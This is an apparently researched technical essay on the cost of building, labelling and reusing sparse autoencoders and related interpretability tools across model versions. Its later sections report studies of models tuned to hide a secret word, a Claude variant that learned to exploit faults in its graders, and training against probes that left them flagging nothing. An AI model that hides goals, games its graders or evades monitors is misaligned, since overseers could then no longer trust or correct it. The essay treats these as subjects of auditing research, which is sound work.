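Suppose the developer's model has 7 billion parameters and activations with 4,096 entries, and she trains an SAE with 131,000 features on 800 million tokens. Without either saving, each token takes 14 billion operations for the model and 6.4 billion for the SAE:

$$(14 + 6.4) \times 10^9 \times (8 \times 10^8) \approx 1.6 \times 10^{19}$$

If the model was pretrained on 2 trillion tokens, pretraining took $8.4 \times 10^{22}$ operations, and building the SAE adds 0.02% to that. One H100 running at 30% of its peak speed would build the SAE in about 15 hours, which costs \$46 at \$3 an hour.

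Covering all 32 layers takes much less than 32 times the compute of covering one, because one forward pass produces the activations for every layer. The total is $1.8 \times 10^{20}$ operations, which is 0.2% of pretraining compute and costs about \$500. The share is smaller for recent models, since developers now pretrain small models on far more than 2 trillion tokens. With the 18 trillion that Alibaba used for Qwen2.5, it falls to 0.002% for one layer and 0.02% for all 32.

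*Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) describes SAEs of about this size, with 131,072 features, for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They were trained on 500 million tokens with a single GPU per model.

But GPU time can differ a lot from what the formula suggests. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) reports 116 A100-hours for an SAE on Qwen3-1.7B and 352 for one on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Both were trained on the same 80 gigabytes of text, and both had 64 times as many features as the activation has entries. The second SAE should have needed about a quarter less compute per token by the formula, but it took three times as many GPU-hours. At \$2 an hour, the two runs would cost about \$230 and \$700. Both are well above \$46 even though the models are much smaller, probably because 80 gigabytes is up to 20 billion tokens.

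### Whether to store the activations

A developer usually has to train several SAEs to try different sparsity settings and learning rates. She can run the model again for each one or save the activations once and reuse them.

Google saved the activations, which took about 20 pebibytes for the whole suite. In 32-bit precision, 8 billion activations from one point in Gemma 2 9B fill about 100 tebibytes. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as regenerating them once. Training a single SAE required reading more than a gibibyte per second, so they built servers that let several training jobs share each read.

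For someone who rents storage, saving the activations may cost more than recomputing them. The activations in the example take up 13 terabytes. At \$20 per terabyte a month, a typical price for cloud storage, keeping them for a month costs \$260, while another forward pass over all the text costs about \$31. Google presumably pays much less for its own disks. A developer without cheap disks would do better to choose the settings in advance and train all the SAEs side by side on each batch of activations as the model produces it. Lieberum and colleagues agree that this is the better choice when the settings are known beforehand.

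### Wider dictionaries

Doubling the number of features doubles only the second term of the formula. In the example, the two terms are equal at about 285,000 features. Below that, most of the compute goes on running the model, so widening the dictionary adds relatively little. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends SAEs with 262,000 features to most people who want to find features linked to a behaviour. Going from 131,000 features to 262,000 would increase the total compute in the example by less than a third.

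The extra features don't all represent new concepts. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The smallest had one feature for San Francisco, the next had two and the largest had eleven. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE did not fire on a sample of 10 million tokens, which left only about 12 million in use. Gao and colleagues reduced the share of silent features to 7% in their 16-million-feature SAE for GPT-4, mainly through better initialisation and the auxiliary loss term.

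### What the published suites cost

Gemma Scope used over 20% of the compute that trained GPT-3, and about 15% of the compute that trained Gemma 2 9B (Google DeepMind, 2024). Both figures come to roughly $6 \times 10^{22}$ operations, thousands of times as many as the single SAE in the example needs.

The suite took a lot of compute because it contains over 2,000 SAEs, each trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens. They cover three points in every layer of the 2B and 9B models and selected layers of the 27B model, with several sparsity levels at most points. Training one of the 131,000-feature SAEs for the 9B model took only about 0.01% of that model's training compute, not counting the forward pass.

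Its successor, Gemma Scope 2, covers five Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters. McDougall and colleagues stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion SAE parameters, but they don't report the compute used. If each parameter was trained on 8 billion tokens, as in most of the first suite, training would have taken about $5 \times 10^{22}$ operations. That would be close to the first suite's total and about 2% of the compute used to pretrain the largest Gemma 3 model.

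Some of the new tools read several layers at once. They are harder to scale because the decoder has to connect every pair of layers, so the computation grows with the square of the number of layers. McDougall and colleagues used a version of Gao's software to make that growth roughly linear. The number of parameters still grows with the square, so they had to split the decoder across many chips.

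OpenAI's SAE for GPT-4 was a single dictionary with 16 million features, trained on 40 billion tokens. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the length of GPT-4's activation vectors. If it is 12,288, as in GPT-3, training the dictionary took about $1.6 \times 10^{22}$ operations with the sparse software, or $10^{23}$ without it. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, so training the SAE with the sparse software took roughly 0.1% as many, plus the forward passes through GPT-4. Even so, Gao and colleagues didn't have enough compute to train it until it stopped improving.

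The formula gives a similar share for Alibaba's Qwen-Scope SAEs. Training them for all 36 layers of Qwen3-8B at two sparsity levels would take about 0.1% of the model's pretraining compute, assuming 8 billion tokens per SAE. The share is small partly because Alibaba pretrained the model on 36 trillion tokens.

### Why finding every feature could cost more than the model

The dictionaries built for these modest figures are incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of the boroughs in their largest SAE. They concluded that they had probably found too few features by orders of magnitude, and that finding all the features in every layer would take much more compute than training the model.

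They reasoned from how often a concept appears in text. They took 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and checked which ones had a feature in each SAE. Common concepts almost always had one, and rare ones usually didn't. A concept had an even chance of getting its own feature when its frequency was slightly below one over the number of features in use. With 12 million features in use, that is roughly once in 12 million tokens. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would therefore need a dictionary of around a billion features.

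A larger dictionary also needs more text. If learning each concept takes a fixed number of examples, the number of training tokens grows in proportion to the number of features. The compute per token grows in proportion too, so total compute grows with the square of the number of features. Gao and colleagues measured slower growth on GPT-4, where the tokens needed for convergence rose with about the 0.65 power of the number of features. They note that tokens can't keep growing more slowly than features indefinitely, because each feature would eventually get almost no training signal.

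The table applies both growth rates to one layer of the 7-billion-parameter model. It starts from 800 million tokens for 131,000 features and gives the cost relative to pretraining.

| Features | Tokens fixed at 800 million | Tokens grow with the 0.65 power | Tokens grow in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 131,000 | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| 1 million | 0.06% | 0.24% | 0.5% |
| 17 million | 0.8% | 19% | 102% |
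| 1 billion | 47% | 156 times | About 3,600 times |

The sparse software would cut the larger figures by up to a factor of six, but a dictionary with a billion features would still cost at least 26 times as much as pretraining. The first column is unrealistic for a dictionary that large, because a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would probably not appear in the training text.

The argument assumes that every rare concept needs its own feature, which may not be true. Templeton and colleagues point out that a few broad features can together identify something specific. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" are enough to identify New York City. The model's size may also limit how many features there are to find. A model with 7 billion parameters would have only seven parameters for each of a billion features, so a complete dictionary for it might contain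 far fewer than a billion features. No one knows how many features a model has, and Templeton and colleagues say they wouldn't know how to tell when they had found them all.

### Dictionaries for one subject

The developer wants features related to cyberattacks, not one for every London borough, and she can make cyberattack concepts common in the autoencoder's training data by choosing the text. If a hacking technique appears once in a billion tokens of web text but once in 10,000 tokens of security manuals, a dictionary of tens of thousands of features trained on the manuals could include one for it.

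This works only if a concept's frequency in the SAE's training data is what matters, not its frequency in the model's pretraining data. Templeton and colleagues couldn't separate the two because they trained their SAEs on a mixture very similar to Sonnet's pretraining data.

A 2024 experiment on Gemma 2B suggests that the SAE's own data does matter. A researcher started with a general SAE trained on web text and used collections of textbooks, each with 1 to 10 million tokens on one subject, to compare three methods:

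- training the general SAE further on the textbooks
- training a new SAE, an eighth as wide, on the textbooks alone
- training an SAE of that smaller size on whatever the general SAE failed to reconstruct, $x - \hat{x}$, so that the two could work together.

The first two methods were slightly better at preserving the model's predictions on the textbooks. But the first found hardly any new features. Its encoder barely changed, and the same passages as before made its features fire most strongly. The third method found features that were rarer and less like those in the general SAE. In a blind comparison of 100 features from the third method and 100 from the new SAE, the third method's features also scored as more specific to the subject.

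One pass over 10 million tokens takes a model of this size a few minutes on an H100, so compute is no obstacle, but finding the text may be. Textbooks on biology and mathematics are easy to collect, but there is much less writing that shows deception or describes how to make weapons, and developers might have to generate it. The experiment covered one layer of one small model, and two people did all the rating, so it is weak evidence about how well the method works for safety.

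### Labelling and checking the features

Before a language model can describe a feature, someone has to find passages that make it fire. For a rare feature, this can mean searching hundreds of millions of tokens. Anthropic does this in two passes. In the first, each machine goes through a slice of the stored activations and saves the data needed for each group of features in a separate file. The second pass takes the features one at a time, measures how much each fires on the surrounding tokens, and saves the results for display.

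A feature description that costs little to produce can be badly wrong. Gao and colleagues give the example of a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". An earlier scoring method rated the description "stop" highly. That description covers every case where the feature fires, but also many where it doesn't. Catching this error requires testing the description on passages where the feature doesn't fire. Gao and colleagues found it "extremely expensive" to do this by having GPT-4 predict the feature's activations, so they mostly used simple word patterns instead. The shuffled-list test that McDougall and colleagues use costs less because it doesn't involve predicting activations.

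No one seems to have published the price of labelling a whole dictionary this way. If a model reads 3,000 tokens to describe a feature and another 3,000 to test the description, at 50 cents per million tokens, each feature costs 0.3 cents to label. The next table compares labelling costs with the cost of compute for one layer of the 7-billion-parameter model, assuming that training text grows as the 0.65 power of dictionary size.

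| Features | Running the model | Training the dictionary | Labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | \$8 | Under \$1 | \$50 |
| 131,000 | \$31 | \$14 | \$390 |
| 1 million | \$120 | \$450 | \$3,100 |
| 17 million | \$740 | \$43,000 | \$50,000 |
| 134 million | \$2,800 | \$1.3 million | \$400,000 |

Labelling is the largest cost up to about 20 million features. Beyond that, training the dictionary costs more, because its cost grows faster than labelling's, which is proportional to the number of features. With the sparse software, training would not cost more than labelling until about 300 million features. A labelling model ten times as expensive would raise that threshold further. For all 32 layers with 131,000 features each, labelling would cost about \$13,000, compared with \$500 for training.

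The developer can avoid most of this by labelling features only when she needs them. Templeton and colleagues say that one or a few well-chosen prompts are typically enough to find the relevant features. She could run some cyberattack requests through the model, rank the features by how strongly they fire and label the top 1,000 for \$3. Part of their case for SAEs over probes is that a developer pays for the dictionary once and gets directions for many concepts, whereas each new probe may need its own labelled dataset. But the dictionary is a one-time cost only while the model stays the same or the dictionary keeps working after the model changes.

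Labelling on demand also makes it harder to use an SAE to find concepts nobody thought to look for. When Templeton and colleagues studied a prompt that made Sonnet claim it had forgotten a word, they noticed an active feature for internal conflict, and strengthening it made the model admit that it couldn't forget. They could recognise the feature because it already had a description. A developer who labels on demand would have to label every feature that fires on the conversation she is studying, which is cheap for one conversation but adds up over thousands.

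Checking the SAE's reconstructions means running the example model a few times on a set of test passages. Lieberum and colleagues used 2,048 passages of 1,024 tokens each, which would cost less than a dollar. People have to check the labels, and at 50 cents each, checking 400 random labels costs \$200 and estimates the share that are right to within about five percentage points. For a first SAE, staff time may well exceed all of these costs, since a week of an engineer's work costs more than training and labelling the 131,000-feature dictionary.

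## Spreading the cost over later versions of a model

A developer who plans ten versions of a model can build a new SAE for each one, or build one SAE and refit it nine times. Refitting needs so few tokens that it could cut the total cost almost tenfold. Checking every refitted SAE properly would use up much of that saving, because a check can cost far more than a refit.

### The arithmetic of reuse

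Let $F$ be the cost of building an SAE, $r$ the cost of refitting it and $v$ the cost of checking it on one version. Building a new SAE for each of $n$ versions costs

$$n(F + v),$$

while building one and refitting it for every later version costs

$$F + (n-1)\,r + nv.$$

The experiment on Mistral-7B in *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* gives a value for $r$, since a refit on 5 million tokens matched an SAE trained from scratch on 800 million. If cost is proportional to tokens, $r$ is $5/800$ of $F$, or about 0.6%. For ten versions that gives:

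| Cost of checking one version | Ten new SAEs | One SAE, refitted nine times | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $10F$ | $1.06F$ | 9.5 times |
| $0.1F$ | $11F$ | $2.06F$ | 5.3 times |
| $0.5F$ | $15F$ | $6.06F$ | 2.5 times |
| $F$ | $20F$ | $11.06F$ | 1.8 times |

When checking costs a tenth of $F$, making refits free would raise the saving only from 5.3 to 5.5 times, while halving the cost of checks would raise it to 6.7 times. Adding versions increases the saving, but never beyond $(F+v)/(r+v)$, which is 160 times without checks and about 10 times with them.

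Token counts also leave out the cost of labelling. For the 131,000-feature SAE on a 7-billion-parameter model, training cost about \$46, labelling \$390 and a check of 400 labels \$200. At those prices, a refit costs about 29 cents. Training, labelling and checking ten new SAEs would cost \$6,360. Training and labelling one SAE, then refitting it nine times with the same checks, would cost about \$2,440, or 2.6 times less. But relabelling every feature after each refit would raise that to about \$5,950 and remove almost all of the saving. Reusing an SAE of this size therefore saves money mainly when the old labels still apply.

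Reuse saves more for very wide dictionaries, because checking a random sample of 400 labels costs the same whatever the width. A 17-million-feature dictionary would cost about \$94,000 to train and label. If its labels carried over and a refit needed the same small share of the training tokens, reuse would be 9.6 times cheaper over ten versions. Including an engineer's software setup time doesn't change the comparison much, since she can rerun the same code whether she refits or rebuilds.

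### Starting from the old SAE

Refitting takes fewer tokens than training from random weights because most of the old directions are already close to useful ones.

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, applied the method to a long series of pretraining checkpoints. Their argument for it is that activations change little at each training step. If $G$ is the largest gradient, $L$ measures how sharply activations respond to the weights, and the learning rate satisfies

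$$\eta < \frac{\varepsilon}{LG},$$

then one step moves an activation by less than $\varepsilon$. The bound covers a single step, so it says little about two versions that are thousands of steps apart.

In practice the method worked over much longer gaps. For Pythia-410M, Xu and colleagues trained the first SAE on 300 million tokens, the next four on 5 million each and the rest on 15 million each. Across 57 checkpoints, that comes to about 1.1 billion tokens, compared with 17 billion if every SAE had been trained on 300 million. The last SAE had similar reconstruction error and sparsity to one trained in the usual way on the final checkpoint, which suggests that small errors don't necessarily build up over a chain of refits.

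The labels are less likely to stay accurate. Xu and colleagues followed features by their position in the dictionary and found that some kept their meaning, while others moved to a new word or broadened from one word to a concept. Most of the training they studied was early and far more disruptive than ordinary tuning, so fewer labels should become wrong across a chain of chat models, though no one seems to have measured how many.

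A short refit may also fail to update rare features. A concept that appears once in a million tokens will appear about five times in a refit on 5 million tokens. If tuning has moved that concept's direction, five examples are probably too few to find the new one, and the overall reconstruction error would hardly show the problem. The developer can add text about the concepts she cares about, as she would when building a dictionary for one subject.

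### Improving the fit to the model's predictions

"End-to-end" training includes the model's predictions in the SAE's loss from the beginning, but the language model then has to run twice forwards and once backwards on every batch. Karvonen's short final stage, which adds them only for the last 25 million tokens, gets a similar result with the loss

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}.$$

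Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the divergence between the model's predictions with and without the copy. The software recalculates $\alpha$ for each batch and treats it as a constant, which keeps the two terms equal in size.

In Karvonen's tests, this took about half the time of full end-to-end training on the same data. The advantage grows with several SAEs, because ordinary training can reuse one set of stored activations for all of them. For six SAEs on a middle layer, Karvonen estimates that end-to-end training needs up to 48 times as much compute to collect activations. The short final stage did worse on the sparsest SAE, which had 20 active features per token and was still improving when training stopped.

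On the 7-billion-parameter model, the final stage uses 25 million tokens at four forward passes each. This takes about a tenth of the compute of the original build, but still roughly 15 times as much as a basic refit on 5 million tokens. It costs less than \$5, so the developer can reasonably run it for every version if she uses the SAE to study how the model reaches its answers. It is harder to justify for finding concepts, since the benefits there were mixed.

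Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, keep the SAE fixed and change the model. They insert the SAE's reconstruction of the activations into the model and train LoRA adapters so that its predictions resemble those of the original model. With 15 million tokens, this closed 30–55% of the gap in loss for Google's SAEs on Gemma 2 models. On Gemma-2-2B, the method took 12 hours to reach one loss level, compared with 243 hours for end-to-end training. At other loss levels, and on a small Llama model, it was 2 to 12 times faster.

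The developer would then be studying a model that her customers don't use, unless she also deployed the corrections and the SAE. The method can't repair drift in the usual sense either. For SAEs with learned thresholds, Chen, Engels and Tegmark correct only the layers after the SAE, because corrections in earlier layers could change how many features fire. The activations entering the SAE and its reconstruction error therefore stay the same. The corrections help the later layers work despite that error, but they don't add concepts that the old SAE can't represent.

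### Other sizes, layers and compressed copies

A refit needs an SAE that already fits the model roughly. When a developer moves to a larger model in the same family, the activations have a different length and the old SAE can't read them at all. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, solve this with two linear maps. One turns the large model's activations into the small model's, and the other goes back:

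$$x_{\text{small}} \approx P_{\downarrow}\,x_{\text{large}} + b_{\downarrow}, \qquad x_{\text{large}} \approx P_{\uparrow}\,x_{\text{small}} + b_{\uparrow}.$$

They fit the maps by running the same text through both models, with a penalty that encourages each map to undo the other. Mapping down, applying the old SAE and mapping up again is equivalent to a single new SAE with the matrices

$$W'_{\text{enc}} = W_{\text{enc}}P_{\downarrow}, \qquad W'_{\text{dec}} = P_{\uparrow}W_{\text{dec}},$$

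and adjusted offsets.

The mapped SAE performs poorly without more training. Between Gemma 2 2B and 9B, it left up to 42% of the variance unexplained. One reason is that all its directions lie in a space with only as many dimensions as the small model's activations, so it misses anything the larger model represents outside that space. It is more useful as a starting point for training. On Pythia models with 70 and 160 million parameters, starting from the mapped SAE took 30–50% fewer operations than training from scratch to explain about 90% of the variance, including the operations used to fit the maps. For small dictionaries, fitting the maps took more operations than it saved.

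These savings are far below the 160-fold reduction from refitting on a new version of the same model. They also come from pairs of models trained on the same data, and a developer's next base model may be trained on different data. Probes transferred more easily. A probe trained on the smaller Pythia model was about as accurate on the larger model's mapped activations as a probe trained directly on the larger model.

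Neighbouring layers of one model are similar enough that an SAE trained on one can be the starting point for an SAE on the other, without any map between them. In *Accelerating Sparse Autoencoder Training via Layer-Wise Transfer Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024) started SAEs for Pythia-160M from those of the layer before or after. With 100 million training tokens, these performed about as well as SAEs trained from scratch on a billion. Total training steps for the model fell by 42% when SAEs started from the previous layer and by 46% when they started from the next. These results fit a simple estimate: if every second layer still needs an SAE trained from scratch and the others take a tenth of the tokens, the saving is 45%. In the 32-layer example, that would cut the \$500 training bill by about \$200.

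Many of the most interpretable features kept their meaning from one layer to the next, so some labels may carry over too. But features in deeper layers were less similar to those of SAEs trained from scratch, and Ghilardi and colleagues advise caution with the last layer.

Reusing SAEs on compressed copies of a model takes even less work. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, removed half the weights from most of the matrices in GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B, choosing those with the least influence on each matrix's output. SAEs for the original models still worked on the pruned ones, with slightly lower quality overall. Pruning the SAEs too gave results similar to training new ones. The unpruned SAE did better than both on at least one measure. At the attention output of Gemma's layer 12, it scored 0.852 for preserving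 the model's predictions, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.821 after a quarter of its weights were removed and 0.824 for a new SAE.

Their experiments don't cover quantization. Duan's probes hardly changed under most forms of quantization, so an SAE will probably keep working too, but the developer should measure its reconstruction error on the quantized model before relying on it.

### Reusing the labeller

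Labelling costs more than training at ordinary sizes, so a developer could also spread the cost of the labelling tool over model versions. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) presents a language model trained to describe a feature from its direction, without searching for passages that activate the feature.

One such labeller works on several dictionaries for the same layer of a model. To use it on another model, the developer trains a light adapter that converts that model's directions into ones the labeller can use. Training the adapter requires no labelled features from the new model. With an adapter, a labeller built for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model described features in the 1-billion-parameter version better than the smaller model's own labeller did. For the 4-billion-parameter version, it did no better than that model's own labeller.

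If this holds for tuned models, relabelling a dictionary would take much less work, so the developer would lose less when old labels stopped fitting. The developer would still need to check a sample of the new labels, because a labeller of this kind uses only the feature's direction and not the text on which the feature fires.

### How much of the drift comes from refitting

Retraining a sparse autoencoder moves its features even when the model hasn't changed. Random batches and further optimisation change the dictionary, and several dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations about equally well. A difference in a feature's direction before and after a refit therefore doesn't by itself show that its label needs rechecking.

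*Null-step control for SAE feature drift* provides a test for this. The researcher refits the old SAE twice with identical settings, once on activations from the tuned model and once on fresh activations from the unchanged one. If a feature's old direction is $d_j$, the two movements are

$$1-\cos(d_j,\,d_j^{\text{tuned}}) \quad\text{and}\quad 1-\cos(d_j,\,d_j^{\text{unchanged}}).$$

Only movement beyond the second figure is evidence that tuning changed anything.

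The correction can be very large. In data covering one model through supervised fine-tuning and four variants of reinforcement learning, the "share" for SAEs with learned thresholds at layer 18 is 95.1%, or 91.3% after adjusting for features that never fire. This is presumably the share of apparent drift that retraining alone produces, since the accompanying paper's title begins *Retraining Is the Confound*. The researchers repeated the SAE fits with different random seeds but did not repeat the fine-tuning, so the percentage could differ a lot for another tuned model.

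Xu and colleagues found that feature directions kept moving long after their meanings had settled, but part of that movement could come from repeatedly retraining the SAEs. They also ran the chain in reverse, from the last checkpoint to the first, and saw the same overall pattern. That rules out an effect of the order but not of retraining. Retraining can't explain all of the movement, though, because the directions stabilised late in pretraining while the SAEs were still being retrained.

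The control requires one extra refit, which costs about 29 cents in the example, and it could avoid many needless label checks. It doesn't detect features that keep the same direction but start firing in new contexts. Galichin and colleagues found such features after chat tuning. To detect them, the developer has to compare the passages on which each feature fires.

A good reconstruction score can't replace either check. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on a small model that does modular arithmetic. Reconstruction stopped improving after about 20 passes over the data, but SAEs with different random seeds kept becoming more alike for over 1,000 passes. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports SAEs that seemed fully trained when judged by reconstruction, even though their directions agreed barely more than random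 ones. A refit inherits its directions from the old SAE, so this should be less of a problem for it than for a new SAE trained on equally few tokens.

### Tools that describe activations in words

Some newer tools produce sentences instead of feature scores. They cost more to train than an SAE of ordinary size, so reusing them on later versions of a model is more valuable.

An activation oracle, which answers questions about another model's activations, is usually a copy of that model with a LoRA correction, trained to read activations inserted into its prompt. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, tested whether such an oracle improves when someone trains it on the tuned model's own activations. They tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to play a game in which the model gives hints about a secret word without saying it. Then they compared three kinds of oracle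 on the copies that had trained only on the game:

| Model whose activations trained the oracle | Named the secret word | Named it or something close |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A copy with a different secret word | 71% | 86% |
| The copy under test, or one with the same word | 35% | 51% |

The frozen oracle did best, and training the oracle on the matching model made it much worse. A linear probe could still find the secret word inside the failing oracle, and the fault lay in the later layers that turn what the oracle has read into an answer. The oracle may have learned to ignore the word as background because it was present in all the training activations, whatever the question.

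That would be a serious blind spot in an audit, because auditors want to find goals that tuning has instilled throughout a model. The evidence is limited to five words and one base model. When the copies had learned to refuse questions about the word, all the oracles did worse and the differences between them were smaller. Still, a developer who retrains an oracle should keep the old one and compare the two oracles' answers.

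A natural language autoencoder (NLA) replaces the SAE's dictionary with text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built them at Anthropic from two language models. A verbalizer reads an activation $h$ and writes a description $z$, and a reconstructor tries to recover the activation from the description alone. Training minimises

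$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2, \qquad z \sim \mathrm{AV}(h),$$

where $\mathrm{AV}$ is the verbalizer and $\mathrm{AR}$ the reconstructor. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that allow a closer reconstruction. Both models first practise on summaries written by Claude, since without this the descriptions can degenerate into garbled text.

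Reinforcement learning for the Gemma 3 27B NLA took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips and cut unexplained variance from 62% to 29%. At \$3 per chip-hour, that costs about \$1,700, not counting the practice stage. By the build-cost formula, training a 131,000-feature SAE on 800 million tokens for a model of that size would cost about \$140, plus labelling. An NLA needs no labels, but it generates a new description each time, using roughly 500 tokens per activation in Anthropic's version.

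Reuse on tuned models looks promising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report good transfer between versions but say they didn't study it carefully. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested published NLAs for four models on lightly tuned copies. Reconstruction got noticeably worse only for the largest model, Llama-3.3-70B. They also measured how far tuning had moved the activations,

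$$\frac{\lVert x_{\text{tuned}} - x_{\text{original}}\rVert^2}{\text{typical spread between prompts}},$$

after scaling all activations to the same length. A value of 1 means that tuning changed an activation about as much as switching to another prompt would. Their models include Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, whose further training on 5.5 trillion tokens corresponds to a tuning fraction of about 23%. But they recommend reuse only after light tuning, so a developer shouldn't assume that it works after training on that scale.

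Blasi Núñez and colleagues also gave the verbalizer the difference between a tuned model's activation and the original model's. It produced the secret word for most of the models trained to hide one, often from tokens before the user's message. To check that a verbalizer can interpret such differences at all, they tested it on word analogies such as king minus man plus woman. When they took the activations from the words themselves, it produced the right answer 80–87% of the time and almost never produced the subtracted word.

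*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) found that unchanged verbalizers output the secret word at 14–27% of token positions in twelve tuned copies. Where the text was identical for copies with different secrets, the verbalizers output the copy's own word at 12–25% of positions and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%, so their output didn't depend on the text alone.

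Checks also take less computation if they read only some positions. On three of four datasets, explaining 5% of the positions achieved nearly 96% of the success rate of explaining them all. The best guide to which positions to read was the structure of the conversation, such as whether a token belonged to the user's message or to the template around it. Torrielli and colleagues worked out which positions to read from explanations they had already judged, so someone looking for a new kind of threat would have to judge some explanations first.

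NLAs invent details, though usually ones that fit the general theme, and they may miss information that a model can use but can't put into words. For example, a model with a hidden trigger might be unable to describe that trigger. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for claims that recur across neighbouring tokens and confirm them by other methods.

### When the developer has to start again

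A new base model ends most of these savings, because its directions may not match the old model's. Mapping an old SAE to the new model might halve the training cost if the two models are closely related. If each check costs a tenth as much as a build, reuse cuts the total cost by a factor of 5.3 for ten versions of one base model, but by only 1.8 for two versions of each of five base models.

If a new architecture has longer activations, the old SAE's matrices no longer fit. If only the attention mechanism changes, as in DeepSeek-V3.2, the old SAE can still read the activations, and the developer can try refitting it. Tools that produce text can handle activations of different lengths through an adapter. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026), for instance, turns an activation of 4,096 entries into 64 artificial tokens for a decoder with a width of 2,560. However, the adapter has to be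 trained again for each model it reads.

Training a model against a tool also means the tool can no longer be reused without refitting. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, such training lowered the scores of both harmful and harmless answers until the old threshold no longer flagged any answers. A developer who trains this way has to refit the tool throughout the run instead of once per version.

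### Whether a refitted SAE is worth having

An SAE that takes little compute to refit is useful only if it does something that a tool needing less compute can't. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on a practical problem, detecting harmful requests to a chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They trained detectors on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on others, including unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's refusals.

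An ordinary linear probe reached an AUC above 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. Detectors that used a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data well. Detectors that used about 20 features could, but did clearly worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks. Refitting the SAE on chat data closed only about half the gap.

An SAE trained from scratch on chat data did no better than the refitted one, so the refit itself wasn't the main problem. The SAEs were losing relevant information. On the unfamiliar prompts, a linear probe scored 0.048 lower on the original SAE's reconstructions than on the activations, and 0.039 lower on the refitted SAE's reconstructions, so the refit recovered only about a fifth of the loss.

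Smith and colleagues gave SAE research a lower priority but kept SAEs as one of their tools, having found them useful for spotting faults in data. One of the best features for separating harmful prompts from harmless ones fired on question marks, and it worked because only the harmless set contained questions. A probe trained on that data could have learned the same shortcut, so removing it may have helped the probes look good. Reading the texts that a linear probe scores highest can reveal similar faults, so the SAE may not have been essential. A developer who uses an SAE only to check data doesn't need to refit it for a new model version, because she can study the data through an old model that already has one.

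*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares trained SAEs with ones whose encoder or decoder kept its random starting values. The best of the partly random SAEs explained 12–13% less variance, but came within 5% of the trained ones at detecting concepts and within 3% at changing a model's output in a targeted way. Either the trained SAEs had learned few of the features that matter for these tasks, or the tests are too easy to reveal what they had learned. In both cases, passing these tests is weak evidence that a refitted SAE works.

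In Anthropic's NLA experiments, AI agents had to discover why a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku behaved oddly. The cause was that the variant had learned to exploit known faults in the models that graded its answers. Agents with an NLA could identify this without seeing the training data. An SAE showed features for individual quirks, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but didn't reliably help agents find what connected them. The comparison doesn't test reuse across model versions, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had started the NLA from the model under investigation.

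SAEs still scale better than NLAs, which are too slow to describe every token in a large training run. An SAE can score each token with a single matrix multiplication. For the developer's cyberattack monitor, a refitted probe needs less compute and is probably more accurate than an SAE or an NLA. An SAE makes more sense if she wants to search millions of conversations for concepts she didn't think to label. She could then use an NLA on the few conversations that look strange.
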